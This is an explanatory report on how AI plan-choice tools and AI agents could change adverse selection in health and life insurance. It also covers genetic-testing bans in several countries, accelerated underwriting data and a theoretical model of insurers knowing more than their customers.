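Gruber and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when AI software helps with the choice of plan. They studied a large private exchange where American retirees buy Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to standard Medicare. Customers must enrol through one of the exchange's roughly 800 brokers, whom it assigns at random. In 2015 most brokers worked without decision support. By 2017 the exchange had built a decision-support tool from the company Picwell into their enrolment software.

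The broker enters the customer's age, sex, location and regular prescriptions. A model trained on the insurance claims of 1.2 million people finds similar patients and uses their medical bills to predict the customer's. The tool applies each plan's rules to the predicted bills to work out how much the customer would pay. It adds the premium, along with a penalty for plans that could leave the customer with very large bills. It then gives each plan a score out of 100 and marks it green, yellow or red.

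In 2015, customers and their brokers gave a dollar of premium about 6.5 times as much weight as a dollar of expected medical bills. In 2017 they weighted the two almost equally. The average customer paid $1,261 a year more in 2015 than the cheapest available plan would have cost them, and $895 more in 2017. Better choices saved an estimated $278 per customer, after adjusting for changes in the plans on offer. The weakest brokers improved most, and calls became about a fifth shorter.

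Customers also sorted themselves more by health. In 2015, people with high and low expected medical costs chose plans with similar premiums, and the healthiest tenth were more likely than others to choose expensive plans. By 2017, people with higher expected costs tended to choose more expensive plans, and the healthiest tenth had become much less likely to do so. The change was smaller when the economists compared plans by the share of medical costs they cover instead of by premium.

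Random assignment makes comparisons between brokers reliable, but every broker had the tool by 2017, so the result on sorting rests on a comparison of two years and can't separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. All four economists own stakes in Picwell, though a finding of worse adverse selection doesn't make the company look good. They did not estimate how much harm the extra sorting caused, partly because risk adjustment pays plans more for sicker members. The customers studied were choosing among health plans, whereas someone considering critical illness insurance can easily buy nothing.

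The tool used only self-reported age, sex and prescriptions, which explained just 7% or so of the variation in customers' medical spending, excluding drugs. Much of the extra sorting probably came from showing people what their existing prescriptions and likely bills would cost them under each plan. An AI agent with full medical records could do more. In a different group of customers, whose past insurance claims were available, the same technology explained 32% of the variation in total spending.

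Kate Bundorf and colleagues offered this tool directly to people choosing Medicare drug plans. Those who used it made better choices, as Gruber and colleagues report, but only a small minority did. An AI agent that compares plans without being asked could reach many people who would never open such a tool.

AI can also worsen selection when sellers use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) reports an experiment with 11,125 brokers at a Chinese company that sells life, health and accident insurance. A randomly chosen half received predictions of which potential customers were likely to buy, based on those customers' responses to online advertisements. Sales measured by premium rose by 14%.

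Customers who bought more cover did not make larger claims if their broker lacked the predictions. If the broker had them, a 1% increase in cover was associated with a rise of about 0.4% in the amount claimed. Liu found no sign that the software had picked out riskier customers or that customers had become more careless once insured. The brokers with predictions seem to have concentrated on likely buyers and spent less effort assessing their risk.

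Brokers in this market help insurers by encouraging applicants to disclose their full medical history. If an AI agent replaced the broker and only answered the questions on the form, insurers could lose this informal check. Liu didn't test such an agent, but the experiment suggests that insurers rely on brokers' efforts, which are easy to overlook.

There appears to be no comparable field trial of a general chatbot that chooses insurance for its users. People already send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million questions about health insurance each week, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*. They ask about comparing plans, handling claims and understanding bills, so only some of the questions concern which policy to buy. Bove (2026), in *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor*, links the demand to the complexity of American health insurance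 and the end of enhanced subsidies that about 24 million people had used. The figures don't show how often people follow the advice or how many ask about life or disability insurance.

### Acting on what the user already knows

An agent could increase adverse selection just by making its user act sooner. If a woman mentioned a slight tremor, the agent could suggest that she apply for insurance before seeing a doctor, even without knowing the cause. If the form included a question about new symptoms, an honest answer would remove much of the advantage, but the questions on the long-term care forms that Oster and colleagues reviewed were mainly about diagnoses.

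Switching policies after purchase can have a similar effect. Armstrong and colleagues note that an American with life insurance can usually cancel at any time, while the insurer must keep renewing the policy at premiums it set in advance. A policyholder who has stayed healthy can apply elsewhere and may get a lower price, while one who has become ill has good reason to keep the existing policy.

Suppose 1,000 people bought the same policy ten years ago. Now 800 are healthy, with expected claims of £250 a year, and 200 are ill, with expected claims of £900. The average is £380. If a tenth of the healthy policyholders leave, the average rises to £391, but if half of them leave, it rises to £467. Healthy policyholders already know that they are well, so they don't need a forecast to decide to leave. At present, many stay because applying for a new policy is too much trouble. An agent like OpenAI's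 dots, which can already look for a cheaper internet deal, could remove most of that trouble if insurers accepted applications from it.

Some healthy users might drop their cover without replacing it. An agent that compared only premiums with expected claims would advise nearly everyone to cancel income protection, because its premiums are well above expected claims. The exceptions would mainly be users who had recently become ill. A better agent would also consider how badly a loss would hurt the user, and might remind a healthy parent to keep paying for life insurance they would otherwise let lapse. The effect on the pool therefore depends on the agent's objective as well as the information it has.

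The effect also depends on whether the agent prompts everyone or only people with bad news. In the first REVEAL trial, many more people planned to change their long-term care insurance than did so within the year. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* reports that 46% of those with e4 and 22% of those without it had such plans. If the two groups were the same size and every change was a purchase, about 90% of the new buyers would have e4 at the rates at which people actually changed their cover. If an agent turned every plan into a purchase, there would be several times as many new buyers, but only about 70% of them would have e4. An agent that helped everyone carry out their plans could therefore make the average new buyer less risky, while one that prompted only users with bad news would push the share with e4 above 90%.

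## What have bans on insurers' use of genetic tests done?

A genetic test can reveal a high risk of disease decades before symptoms appear, and many governments now ban insurers from using the results. This is the nearest precedent for AI agents whose health forecasts stay private, because the bans deliberately let buyers know something that the price doesn't reflect.

The comparison is imperfect because an agent could give every user a health forecast, while few people have taken a genetic test that reveals much about their future health, and most who have did so by choice. A ban that causes little trouble while tests are rare might work much less well once forecasts are common.

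### Where life insurers may use genetic tests

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, or GINA, restricts health insurers' use of genetic information, which includes a relative's genetic disease. According to Insurance Journal's *New law prohibits insurers from genetic discrimination* (2008), GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Insurers that sell health coverage to individuals can no longer price by health at all, so an applicant's private forecast of their health matters most in the products GINA leaves out.

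Some states go further. Florida bans life insurers from using genetic information, and the legal scholar Anya Prince (2026) has urged other states to follow. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2026) has been working on a weaker model law, largely copied from Tennessee's. The model law's sponsor, the Michigan legislator Brenda Carter, told colleagues that it would not prohibit use outright. The draft that Prince criticised would only stop insurers from cancelling cover on the basis of genetic information alone. American life insurers must generally keep renewing policies anyway, so this restriction would change very little.

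State laws also differ in what health information they let insurers use. *Protected Features and Comparisons* quotes one that lets life insurers read an applicant's medical record and consider any diagnosis in it, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. Another requires written consent before an insurer sees genetic data but lets it request existing health information. In California, Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara sponsored a bill to restrict both life and disability insurers. The California Assembly's analysis lists the ancestry-testing company Ancestry among the bill's supporters and several insurance organisations among its opponents.

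Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 bars anyone who offers goods or services, including insurers, from requiring a genetic test or refusing to serve someone who declines to take one or reveal the result. They also need written consent to collect, use or disclose results (Tiller, 2025). Violating the Act is a crime. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act in 2020.

Britain relies mainly on a voluntary code, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*. Under this agreement between the government and the insurers' trade body, insurers may ask for a predictive test result only if the test was for Huntington's disease and the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. Insurers can seek approval to use other tests for large policies, but only the Huntington's test has been approved so far.

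The campaign group AGenDA told New Zealand's parliament that insurers there could lawfully use genetic results for health, life and travel cover, and that no other OECD country left people so unprotected. Parliament has since given the government power to regulate this, but Tiller reported in October 2025 that no protection was yet in place.

| Place | Life insurers' use of predictive genetic results | Main exception |
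|---|---|---|
| US (federal law) | Allowed | Some states restrict it |
| Florida | Banned | Diagnosed diseases |
| Canada | Banned without written consent | Results the applicant agrees to share |
| UK | Restricted by a voluntary code | Huntington's results for life cover above £500,000 |
| Australia | Banned since 8 October 2026 | Volunteered results that do not disadvantage the applicant |
| New Zealand | Allowed | The government may make regulations |

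The British exception covers large policies, the purchases that worry actuaries most. In the earlier example of a rare gene, most of the increase in the premium came from carriers buying ten times as much cover as other people. Letting insurers ask for test results only on large policies removes most of that extra cost, while ordinary buyers can still keep their results private.

### How Australia's ban works

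Australia used to have a similar exception. Under an industry moratorium that began in 2019, insurers could ask for genetic results only above certain amounts of cover. Regulation Tomorrow lists these as A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness and A$4,000 a month for income protection. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), called the Act below, removed this exception. Someone with a worrying result can now keep it private while applying for A$5 million of cover.

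The Act defines genetic testing broadly, to include any analysis or interpretation of information derived from a person's DNA, RNA or chromosomes. The definition also covers analysis of proteins, biomarkers (measurable signs of what is happening in the body) and metabolites (the small molecules the body makes and breaks down), if the purpose is to infer someone's genes or predict their risk of a disease.

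"Protected genetic information" includes the results of such testing and the fact that the applicant or a blood relative has had a test, plans to have one or has been advised to have one. It also includes information from taking part in medical research.

Insurers may still ask about diagnosed diseases. Suppose a man has Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. The insurer may not use his genetic result, even if he develops bowel cancer, but it may then use the cancer diagnosis and information about his treatment and outlook. It may also use the name of a disease diagnosed in one of his relatives. The industry's code limits questions on family history to parents, siblings and children. Access to family history should hold down the cost of the ban, since Haçarız and colleagues estimated that premiums would rise much less if insurers could still ask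 about it.

The line between a disease and a predisposition is not always clear. Doctors may say that a healthy person "has" Lynch syndrome or Huntington's disease when they mean only that the person carries the gene. Tiller, who led the Monash University project that studied the moratorium, asked in writing, on behalf of more than 60 organisations, that a diagnosis count only once the disease had produced signs or symptoms. Parliament did not add those words. Instead, Australian Treasury's *Insurance Contracts Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance) Regulations 2026* (2026), a draft explanation of the supporting rules, gives a non-exhaustive list of 14 predispositions for which testing information is protected, including Huntington's, Lynch syndrome and the BRCA mutations.

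An insurer "solicits" protected information if it requests it, offers an incentive for it or otherwise encourages someone to provide it. Recommending a genetic test counts, even if the applicant never takes it. So does asking for a kind of information that includes protected information. The government's explanatory memorandum, quoted by the Senate Economics Legislation Committee, gives the example of requesting someone's full medical records when they might contain genetic results. Underwriters who used to ask doctors for the whole file must now ask for something narrower. Financial advisers told the committee that doctors would have to check files more carefully before replying, which could cause delays and raise costs.

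An insurer breaks the law if, in a decision about a policy, it takes into account underwriting in which anyone involved solicited or used protected information. This applies even if the information didn't change the outcome or the insurer outsourced the work. According to the memorandum, an insurer that receives a result by accident and only files or disposes of it should not be liable.

Both penalties depend on an insurer's decision about a policy. Tiller saw this gap when the bill was still in draft. Several people had described insurers telling a broker that they might consider a client's application after a genetic test, which is soliciting but not yet a decision to accept or refuse the client. Tiller proposed making soliciting itself an offence, but the final Act does not.

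The criminal offence carries strict liability, so a prosecutor need not show that the insurer meant to break the law. The fine is up to 60 penalty units, the standard unit for fines in Australian law. The civil penalty is up to 5,000 units, or A$1.65 million (Cueto, 2026, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*), and companies can face more. The financial regulator, ASIC, enforces the ban. Applicants can also complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), whose rules used to exclude many complaints about underwriting. AFCA has now changed its rules so that it can formally hear these cases (Libatique, 2026, *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints*).

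The Act also protects applicants who don't disclose protected information. Withholding it is not in itself a misrepresentation, and the wider duty of disclosure does not cover it. Insurers also cannot refuse a later claim by treating an undiagnosed predisposition as a pre-existing condition. Without these changes, insurers could easily have evaded the ban by contesting claims from people who hadn't disclosed results that insurers weren't allowed to ask about.

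People who disclosed a genetic result before the ban gain less from it. If a woman disclosed a BRCA mutation in 2020 and has paid a higher premium since, the insurer doesn't have to lower it unless they both agree to change the policy. She could apply for a new policy, but she would be older and perhaps in worse health. Tiller and the Australian Human Rights Commission (2025) both pressed for changes to the bill, and the Commission later asked the Senate committee to extend the ban to existing policies. One obstacle was the possible objection that removing the extra charge would unconstitutionally take the insurer's property without fair compensation.

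### When only good results count

Applicants may volunteer a genetic result if the insurer has not asked for it, they consent in writing, and its use does not disadvantage them. This exception helps someone whose mother had Huntington's disease but who has not inherited the mutation. Without the exception, the insurer could charge that person more because of family history and would have to ignore the test showing that the extra charge was unjustified.

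The same exception could undo much of the pooling that a ban creates. In the earlier risk class of 1,000 people, 750 have a fair price of £200 and 250 have a fair price of £600. Under a complete ban, the insurer would offer them all £300. If the 750 volunteer their good results and the insurer charges them £200, the other 250 must pay £600. Everyone then pays what they would have paid without a ban, even though the insurer has used no bad results.

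The Act seems to allow this. It forbids disadvantaging the people covered by the contract in question, and charging other customers more does not disadvantage them. An insurer that advertised discounts for good genetic results would probably be soliciting those results, because the definition of soliciting includes offering incentives. But if users' AI agents worked out that good results lowered the price, the agents could volunteer them without any advertisement.

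Australian insurers had recognised this danger by 1999, when their trade body proposed a policy that ruled out cheaper premiums for people with good genetic results, partly to avoid creating an "uninsurable genetic underclass". The policy still included this promise in 2005 but no longer did by 2016, and the new version didn't explain why. Tiller asked the Treasury to restore it, so that a good result could cancel an extra charge for family history but never bring the price below the standard rate, though the Act contains no such limit.

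### What followed the earlier bans

Canada offers the best chance to compare predictions with what happened, because the Canadian Institute of Actuaries had warned of premium rises of 30% to 50%. No published study appears to isolate the law's effect on premiums or claims. Without one, a rise of 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed amid changes in interest rates, death rates and competition, though a rise as large as the institute predicted would have been hard to miss.

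Australian figures suggest why the effect might be small. Tiller quotes the Council of Australian Life Insurers, the industry body, as counting 90 cases in 2022 in which genetic results led to worse terms. That was less than 0.05% of underwriting decisions. If insurers had had to give those 90 people standard terms, and each was ten times as likely to claim as anyone else, the break-even premium would have risen by about 0.45%. If each had also bought ten times as much cover, it would have risen by about 4.5%.

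Ninety may be too low for this purpose. It leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal and people who avoided testing, and both groups may apply now. The calculation also covers the genetic tests of 2022, when few people knew their polygenic indexes, so it is a poor guide to a market in which most applicants have a forecast.

Compliance is hard to judge because insurers hold most of the evidence. The Australian moratorium required them to record every genetic result they received from 2019, but their trade body later said it had collected the data only from the start of 2021. The trade body had also agreed in writing to give the Monash researchers annual figures, but Tiller says the first set came late and incomplete, and that no more followed. The Monash project concluded in 2023 that the moratorium was inadequate. In Britain, insurers report the results they receive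 and any complaints under the voluntary code. A voluntary rule can therefore produce useful data if insurers are willing to supply them.

The main suspicion in Canada is that insurers infer genetic results from other information. Tiller cites reports that some insurers have tried to do this by looking at applicants' medical care, in some cases successfully, but gives no count of cases. For example, an underwriter who sees yearly colonoscopies from the age of 30 might guess that the applicant has Lynch syndrome.

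### Does fear of insurers stop people taking tests?

The main argument for a ban is that fear of insurers leads people to refuse tests that could help them. Someone who learns of a high risk of bowel cancer can have regular checks, and doctors can remove growths before they become dangerous. Genetic research also needs volunteers. The ALS Association, a US charity for people with motor neurone disease, has argued that restrictions on insurers would encourage people to join medical studies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What If Life Insurance Applicants Know They Have Harmful Genes?* (2025).

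There is good evidence that people fear insurers' use of their genetic data. The Senate committee heard about a 2019 survey of nearly 1,500 Australian adults, in which more than 80% were highly concerned about it. Stated worries don't always change what people do, but in a Victorian study of families affected by bowel cancer, the share of people who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told them that testing could affect their insurance. This fits the earlier finding from Pennsylvania that women worried about life insurers were less likely to take a BRCA test.

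People may be more afraid than the odds justify. Australia's superannuation funds told the committee that about 10% of people who disclosed a genetic result in 2021 received worse terms or a refusal. But the people who disclosed may have had the least worrying results, and even a 10% chance of worse terms or a refusal could deter someone with a family to support.

None of this shows that a ban increases testing. A ban can do so only if people know about it and believe that insurers will obey it, and Australia's ban is only two months old. The Act requires a review every five years, but Parliament did not adopt Tiller's proposal to make insurers collect the data a review would need.

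The argument also applies only partly to AI agents. An agent can make a forecast nobody asked for, so there may be no decision for fear to influence. But people who worry about insurers might refuse to connect their medical records or avoid mentioning a symptom, and so lose any help the agent could have given. No one seems to have measured this.

### Why insurers object

American life insurers argue that they need to know what the applicant knows to charge the right price. An executive of their trade body, the American Council of Life Insurers, told legislators that letting applicants withhold genetic information could raise costs. In *Genetic Testing in Underwriting*, Born (2019) adds that some results are valuable to underwriters, especially those that doctors rely on for treatment.

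This is the standard argument about adverse selection, and nobody disputes the logic, but people disagree about how many people would know something useful and how much cover they would buy. Australian financial advisers warned the Senate committee, without offering an estimate, that the bill placed no limit on how much insurance people with worrying results could seek, and that existing policyholders would bear the cost after several years of large premium rises.

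Australia's life insurers supported the ban. In *Treasury Laws Amendment Draft legislation 2025*, CALI, the industry council that counted the 90 cases, welcomes that insurers can still ask about current health and diagnosed conditions. Insurers can also still use family history. Companies that expected serious losses would probably have fought harder, so their support suggests they think the losses from not using today's genetic test results are manageable. They might view a ban on using any health forecast differently.

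### Would the bans cover an AI agent's forecast?

No court appears to have decided how any of these laws applies to an AI agent. The table gives a reading of the Australian Act, which has the widest definition.

| What the agent uses to make a forecast | Is the forecast protected? |
|---|---|
| A DNA file | Almost certainly |
| A DNA file combined with medical records | Probably |
| Proteins or cholesterol in a blood test | Apparently, but unsettled |
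| Heart rate, sleep and movement from a watch | Probably not |
| Diagnoses, age, weight and smoking | No |

If a user uploads DNA data from an ancestry company and the agent calculates a polygenic index, the agent is analysing information derived from DNA, which is how the Act defines genetic testing. A single score that combines the index with blood pressure and smoking is harder to classify. Calculating it still involves analysing DNA, and an insurer that asked for it would be asking for something that includes genetic information. But the Act does not mention derived risk scores, although one person asked the Senate committee to have the bill cover them explicitly. An insurer might argue that the combined score reveals nothing about the user's genes, or that a user has not "undergone" a test when a program re-reads their old data.

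The rule on biomarkers could apply much more broadly. An agent that uses cholesterol, a biomarker, to predict a heart attack is predicting the risk of a future disease. Read literally, the Act treats that prediction as a genetic test result, even though no one has looked at the user's DNA. The same reading would also disrupt ordinary underwriting, because life insurers use blood tests to estimate how long applicants will live. Parliament probably did not mean to forbid that, since the memorandum mentions preserving insurers' access to information about current health, but the Act's exceptions cover only diagnosed diseases. The government can settle the matter by regulation, but the 2026 draft dealt with predispositions and enforcement and left this question open.

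One way to reconcile the two is to look at the purpose of the analysis. A cholesterol reading would then be ordinary health information when a doctor uses it to check a patient's present condition, but protected when an agent uses it to forecast disease. An applicant might have to reveal the reading but not the agent's forecast.

Watch data probably fall outside the Act. Some scientists call a resting heart rate a biomarker, but the Act uses that word beside proteins and metabolites, which suggests that Parliament had laboratory tests in mind. The Act does not protect a forecast like Delphi-2M's, which is made from diagnoses and habits, however accurate it is. An agent might also identify a probable BRCA carrier from her relatives' cancers without using any genetic data. The Human Rights Commission and Tiller asked for protection to cover genetic information that insurers infer from someone's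 medical care, but the Act has no such clause.

Other countries' definitions are narrower. Canada's law covers tests that analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes. GINA also covers analyses of proteins and metabolites, but only if they detect "genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes" (quoted in Prince, 2025). A protein test that predicted heart disease without detecting any of these would not count. Prince recommended this definition for the American model law on life insurance, which could therefore protect a polygenic index but not an equally accurate forecast from blood proteins.

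These distinctions make little economic sense, because a user who knows from a blood test that they have twice the average risk can cause the same adverse selection as one who knows it from DNA. The bans single out genes for other reasons, such as the wish to encourage testing and the feeling that people shouldn't pay more for something they were born with. Protecting AI forecasts in general would need a different justification, because many of these forecasts depend partly on how people live.

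### When software is the one disclosing

The Australian exception for volunteered results applies if the applicant, their doctor or "an agent of the life insured" knowingly gives the information to the insurer. The agent can also give written consent. In law, "agent" normally means a person or company, such as a broker, with authority to act for someone else. Software is not a legal person, so a court might treat an AI agent as the applicant's tool and its message as the applicant's own.

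If a user tells one of OpenAI's dots to send whatever will get the best price, and it sends a DNA result that the user has forgotten about, it is unclear whether the user has "knowingly" given the insurer that result. It is also unclear whether a general instruction, or a box that the software ticks, counts as written consent. The Human Rights Commission objected even to letting brokers consent for their clients, because brokers may have a financial interest in the sale. An AI agent whose maker earned a commission from the insurer would raise the same concern.

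The dot's mistakes should do less harm with genetic results than with other health data. If it sends an insurer a bad genetic result, the insurer is still barred from using it against the applicant, no matter who counts as the sender. A month of worrying blood pressure readings would not be protected this way unless a court interpreted "biomarkers" very broadly.

An Australian life insurer could be liable if its application form had a button that imported everything the applicant's agent held, because that information may well include genetic results. Such a request closely resembles the memorandum's example of requesting full medical records. The Act applies whether or not the information affects the result, so the insurer could be liable even if its underwriting software ignored the genetic data. It would be safer to ask the agent for specific facts, such as diagnoses and recent treatment,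 and to have genetic data removed before anything is sent.

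## Can insurers know more than their customers do?

In most of the cases so far, buyers knew something that insurers did not, but the reverse can also happen. An applicant may know that she has missed several credit card payments but not what they imply about how long she will live. Her insurer may have bought a score that forecasts mortality from her credit history. In *Inverse selection*, Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) use the title phrase for this situation, where the insurer, through statistics, knows more about the customer's risk than the customer does.

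An insurer can have this advantage and still not know a basic fact about the applicant, such as whether she smokes. This is increasingly common among American life insurers because they have replaced many medical exams with data and models.

### What insurers collect

In 2023, fourteen American states surveyed life insurers about their use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an association of state regulators, published the findings in *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of the 161 companies that answered the opening questions, 76 used AI and another 18 were planning or exploring it. The survey counted ordinary statistical regression as AI, and almost none of the underwriting models used deep learning, the technique behind Delphi-2M.

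About 48 of those 94 companies also answered questions about pricing and underwriting. The table shows how many of them reported using each type of data. Some were still planning or exploring their AI systems.

| Type of data | Insurers |
|---|---|
| Medical | 41 |
| Demographic | 24 |
| Driving behaviour | 21 |
| Credit-based insurance scores | 20 |
| Public records | 15 |
| Biometrics | 3 |
| Online media | 0 |

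The medical data often come from specialist companies. Milliman IntelliScript supplies prescription histories, which can reveal a condition that an applicant left off the form. For example, someone who collects insulin every month almost certainly has diabetes. ExamOne supplies laboratory results. Insurers also share coded information from earlier applications through MIB, formerly the Medical Information Bureau, so an applicant who told one insurer about a heart murmur can't easily hide it from the next.

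For credit data, the insurers mentioned TransUnion and its TrueRisk Life score, which predicts mortality from a person's credit history. Most companies did not tell customers which external data they used, and most had no process for customers to dispute it. An applicant may therefore pay more because of information that is wrong or that she doesn't know the insurer has.

Only 3 of the 94 companies were considering AI for wearable devices, and all three were still doing research. This count could miss some life insurers' wearable-linked policies, because the survey left out systems that apply fixed rules, such as tables of points. John Hancock's Vitality programme, for example, rewards policyholders for exercise that a watch records. These data mostly arrive after the underwriter has set the price, so they do little to correct it. They may be more useful after some years, when an insurer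 could see how exercise relates to deaths among its customers, which no single customer can observe.

The survey covered only life insurance. Some companies mentioned AI projects on disability products, but there are no comparable figures for disability insurers, who also need to predict illnesses that rarely kill.

### Replacing the medical examination

In accelerated underwriting, an insurer first checks whether the applicant's age, product and amount of cover qualify. It then orders records such as prescriptions, driving history and MIB reports. It applies a set of rules or a predictive model to these records to decide whether to approve the applicant in a particular risk class, pass the case to a human underwriter, or require the usual medical examination.

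The reinsurer Gen Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, surveyed 30 American life insurers for its *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025). On average, 59% of applications qualified for accelerated underwriting, up from 42% in 2021. About 12% of all applications qualified for a fully automated decision. The median time to a decision was 7 days with accelerated underwriting and 22 days with traditional underwriting.

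Some insurers order data before they check whether an applicant qualifies. Among the 17 that gave details, nearly half ordered credit information at this stage and about a third ordered prescription histories. None ordered electronic health records or a doctor's statement this early. Insurers often use those later to check their decisions, and 41% of companies order health records for some policies after selling them.

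The Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* reports that programmes that use more data sources also tend to waive more examinations. An insurer can therefore gather more data about an applicant overall and still miss a problem that a waived examination would have caught.

### How often the data get it wrong

In *Accelerated Underwriting*, Seeman and Herzog (2024) of Munich Re, another reinsurer, measured that loss using 11 years of audits covering more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes. Insurers run these audits in two ways. In a random holdout, they fully underwrite some applicants who would have skipped the examination. In a post-issue audit, they check the applicant's medical records after selling the policy.

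In 81% of cases, the audit put the person in the same risk class as the accelerated process had. Most of the attention goes to the other 19% and the resulting "mortality slippage", insurers' term for the increase in expected deaths from skipping the examination. Seeman and Herzog estimated slippage at 12% from the random holdouts and 15% from the post-issue audits. Two-thirds of the insurers in Gen Re's survey put their own figure between 6% and 15%.

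If full underwriting would produce average expected claims of £300 in a risk class, slippage of 12% raises the average to £336. If all of the increase came from the 19% whom the audit moved, their expected claims would be about 63% above the average for the class. The insurer had placed some of them in too strict a class, so the gap for the rest must be larger.

The two methods' results differ partly because they detect different things. A doctor's file may contain an old diagnosis that no blood test would reveal, while insurers' laboratories test for nicotine, and doctors don't always know that a patient smokes. Also, when applicants learn that the insurer has selected them for a holdout, around 10% withdraw and others may answer more truthfully.

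Not all slippage comes from private knowledge, because an applicant may be as unaware of her high blood sugar as the insurer is. But smokers know that they smoke, and 40% of the more than 1,400 tobacco users whom the audits confirmed had not disclosed their tobacco use.

Slippage was lower on larger policies, perhaps because insurers demand more data and involve human underwriters more often for them. This is mildly reassuring, since the earlier models of genetic testing were most sensitive to people with bad test results buying very large policies. Slippage was higher among older applicants, for whom blood tests and examinations matter more.

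These figures are estimates of future deaths, based on the class each person should have been in. There have been too few claims to check them, because most programmes started in 2017 or 2018 and insure mainly young, healthy people. About a fifth of the insurers that answered Gen Re's question don't allow for slippage in their prices.

Slippage has also risen over time. Seeman and Herzog suggest that applicants may have become more aware that they can avoid a blood test. AI agents could spread that awareness much faster, for example by directing a user with an unrecorded health problem to an insurer that skips examinations. Nobody has shown that this happens, but if it does, insurers should be able to detect it with random holdouts long before it affects claims.

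### When the insurer knows what the facts mean

Under accelerated underwriting, the applicant knows how she lives and the insurer knows what people like her have tended to die of, so each has only part of the relevant information. Brunnermeier and colleagues built their model around this division.

In the model, one insurer sells to a customer whose risk depends on two characteristics. The customer knows the first, such as whether he lives carefully. Neither side can observe the second, such as a hidden physical vulnerability. The insurer doesn't know the first characteristic either, but unlike the customer, it knows from data on many other people how the two are correlated.

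A small example shows why the correlation matters. Half of all customers are careful and half are careless. Half are vulnerable and half are not. Their expected claims are as follows.

| | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | £100 | £500 |
| Careless | £200 | £600 |

If many vulnerable people have watched a parent fall ill, they may look after themselves, and careless people could then be the safer group. Suppose the insurer's data could show any of three correlations, which customers consider equally likely.

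| Correlation between carelessness and vulnerability | Careless customers who are vulnerable | Expected claim, careful | Expected claim, careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | £400 | £300 |
| 0 | 50% | £300 | £400 |
| +0.5 | 75% | £200 | £500 |

Following the paper, assume that people dislike risk in a way that makes the first part of their cover the most valuable. If x is the share of the loss that a policy covers:

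most a customer will pay = x × expected claim + £100 × [1 − (1 − x)²]

For full cover, this is £100 more than the expected claim.

If customers also knew the correlation, the insurer would face ordinary adverse selection. With a correlation of 0, it does best by offering full cover for £450, which careless customers take, and half cover for £225, which careful customers take. Careless customers would have paid £500 for full cover, but they would switch to half cover if the insurer charged more than £450. The insurer's average profit is £62.50 per customer.

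The insurer earns the same if the correlation is −0.5, with the two groups' roles reversed. If the correlation is +0.5, the groups differ so much that the insurer does best to sell only full cover, at £600, and leave careful customers uninsured. Its profit then averages £50 across all customers.

### Why the insurer hides some findings and reveals others

Now suppose that only the insurer knows the correlation. It would like to adjust its offers to each finding, because that lets it charge different customers different prices. But the more closely its offers follow its findings, the more customers can learn from them. For example, a customer who sees only full cover at £600 can work out that the correlation must be +0.5.

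The insurer can avoid this problem by making the same offer for two different findings. If customers know only that the correlation is either −0.5 or 0, a careful customer expects claims of £350, the average of £400 and £300. A careless customer also expects £350, so neither can infer anything about his risk from how he lives. Customers then have no private knowledge to guard against, and the insurer can sell everyone full cover for £450 and make £100 on average.

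The insurer can't hide the third finding as well. If customers considered all three findings possible, a careless customer would expect claims of £400 and a careful one £300, just as if the correlation were 0. Their private knowledge would matter again, and the insurer would have to go back to offering full cover for £450 and half cover for £225. The table compares the possibilities, averaged over the three findings.

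| What the insurer reveals | Insurer's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding | £58 | £17 | £75 |
| Nothing | £63 | £25 | £88 |
| Only whether the correlation is +0.5 | £83 | £0 | £83 |

The full model allows any correlation within a range, but the solution has the same form. The insurer pools every correlation on one side of a threshold and discloses the exact correlation on the other. It sets the threshold so that, within the pool, customers' own information is worthless on average. It has no reason to be vague outside the pool, because there it earns at least as much on average from revealing two correlations separately as from letting customers believe something in between.

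The insurer earns at least as much as it would in a market where everyone knows the correlation, and it earns more wherever it pools. Customers lose the discount they used to get from their private knowledge. Total welfare rises in the example because more people get full cover, but the insurer keeps all of the gain.

This result holds only if the insurer commits in advance to a rule about what it will reveal. Otherwise, an insurer that found a correlation of +0.5 would be tempted to offer everyone full cover at £450, as if it had found one of the other two correlations. It would make £100 per customer instead of £50 until customers realised what it was doing. Brunnermeier and colleagues report in ongoing work that an insurer unable to commit loses much of its advantage, but only if customers draw perfect inferences.

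### Customers who draw the wrong conclusion

Few people update their beliefs about a correlation when they read an insurance quote, so Brunnermeier and colleagues consider two kinds of customer who don't reason this well.

A gullible customer believes whatever correlation the insurer reports. Suppose the true correlation is −0.5, but the insurer reports +0.5. Careless customers now expect claims of £500 and will pay £600 for full cover, although the insurer expects to pay them only £300. Even if careful customers buy nothing, the average profit is £150, compared with £100 when the insurer pools and customers reason correctly. In the paper, the insurer goes further and sells people more than full cover against a risk they overestimate.

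A naive customer ignores what the offers reveal and keeps his original belief. The insurer can't change that belief, but it can profit when the belief is wrong. An insurer that knows the correlation earns more on average than one that doesn't, though it earns less for some correlations.

When customers fail to learn from insurers' offers, the most generous cover tends to go to the people least likely to claim. Claims data from such a market could look like advantageous selection, but the cause would be customers' mistaken beliefs about risk rather than their caution.

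The paper is theoretical, and no one appears to have tested whether insurers behave this way. It suggests some tests, such as looking for policies that cluster together when insurers have the data to separate them. The regulators' survey is consistent with one part of the theory, since most insurers kept their external data sources to themselves. But they may have done so out of habit or for commercial secrecy. Life insurance also has many competing sellers, while the main model has only one.

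### Competition and forced publication

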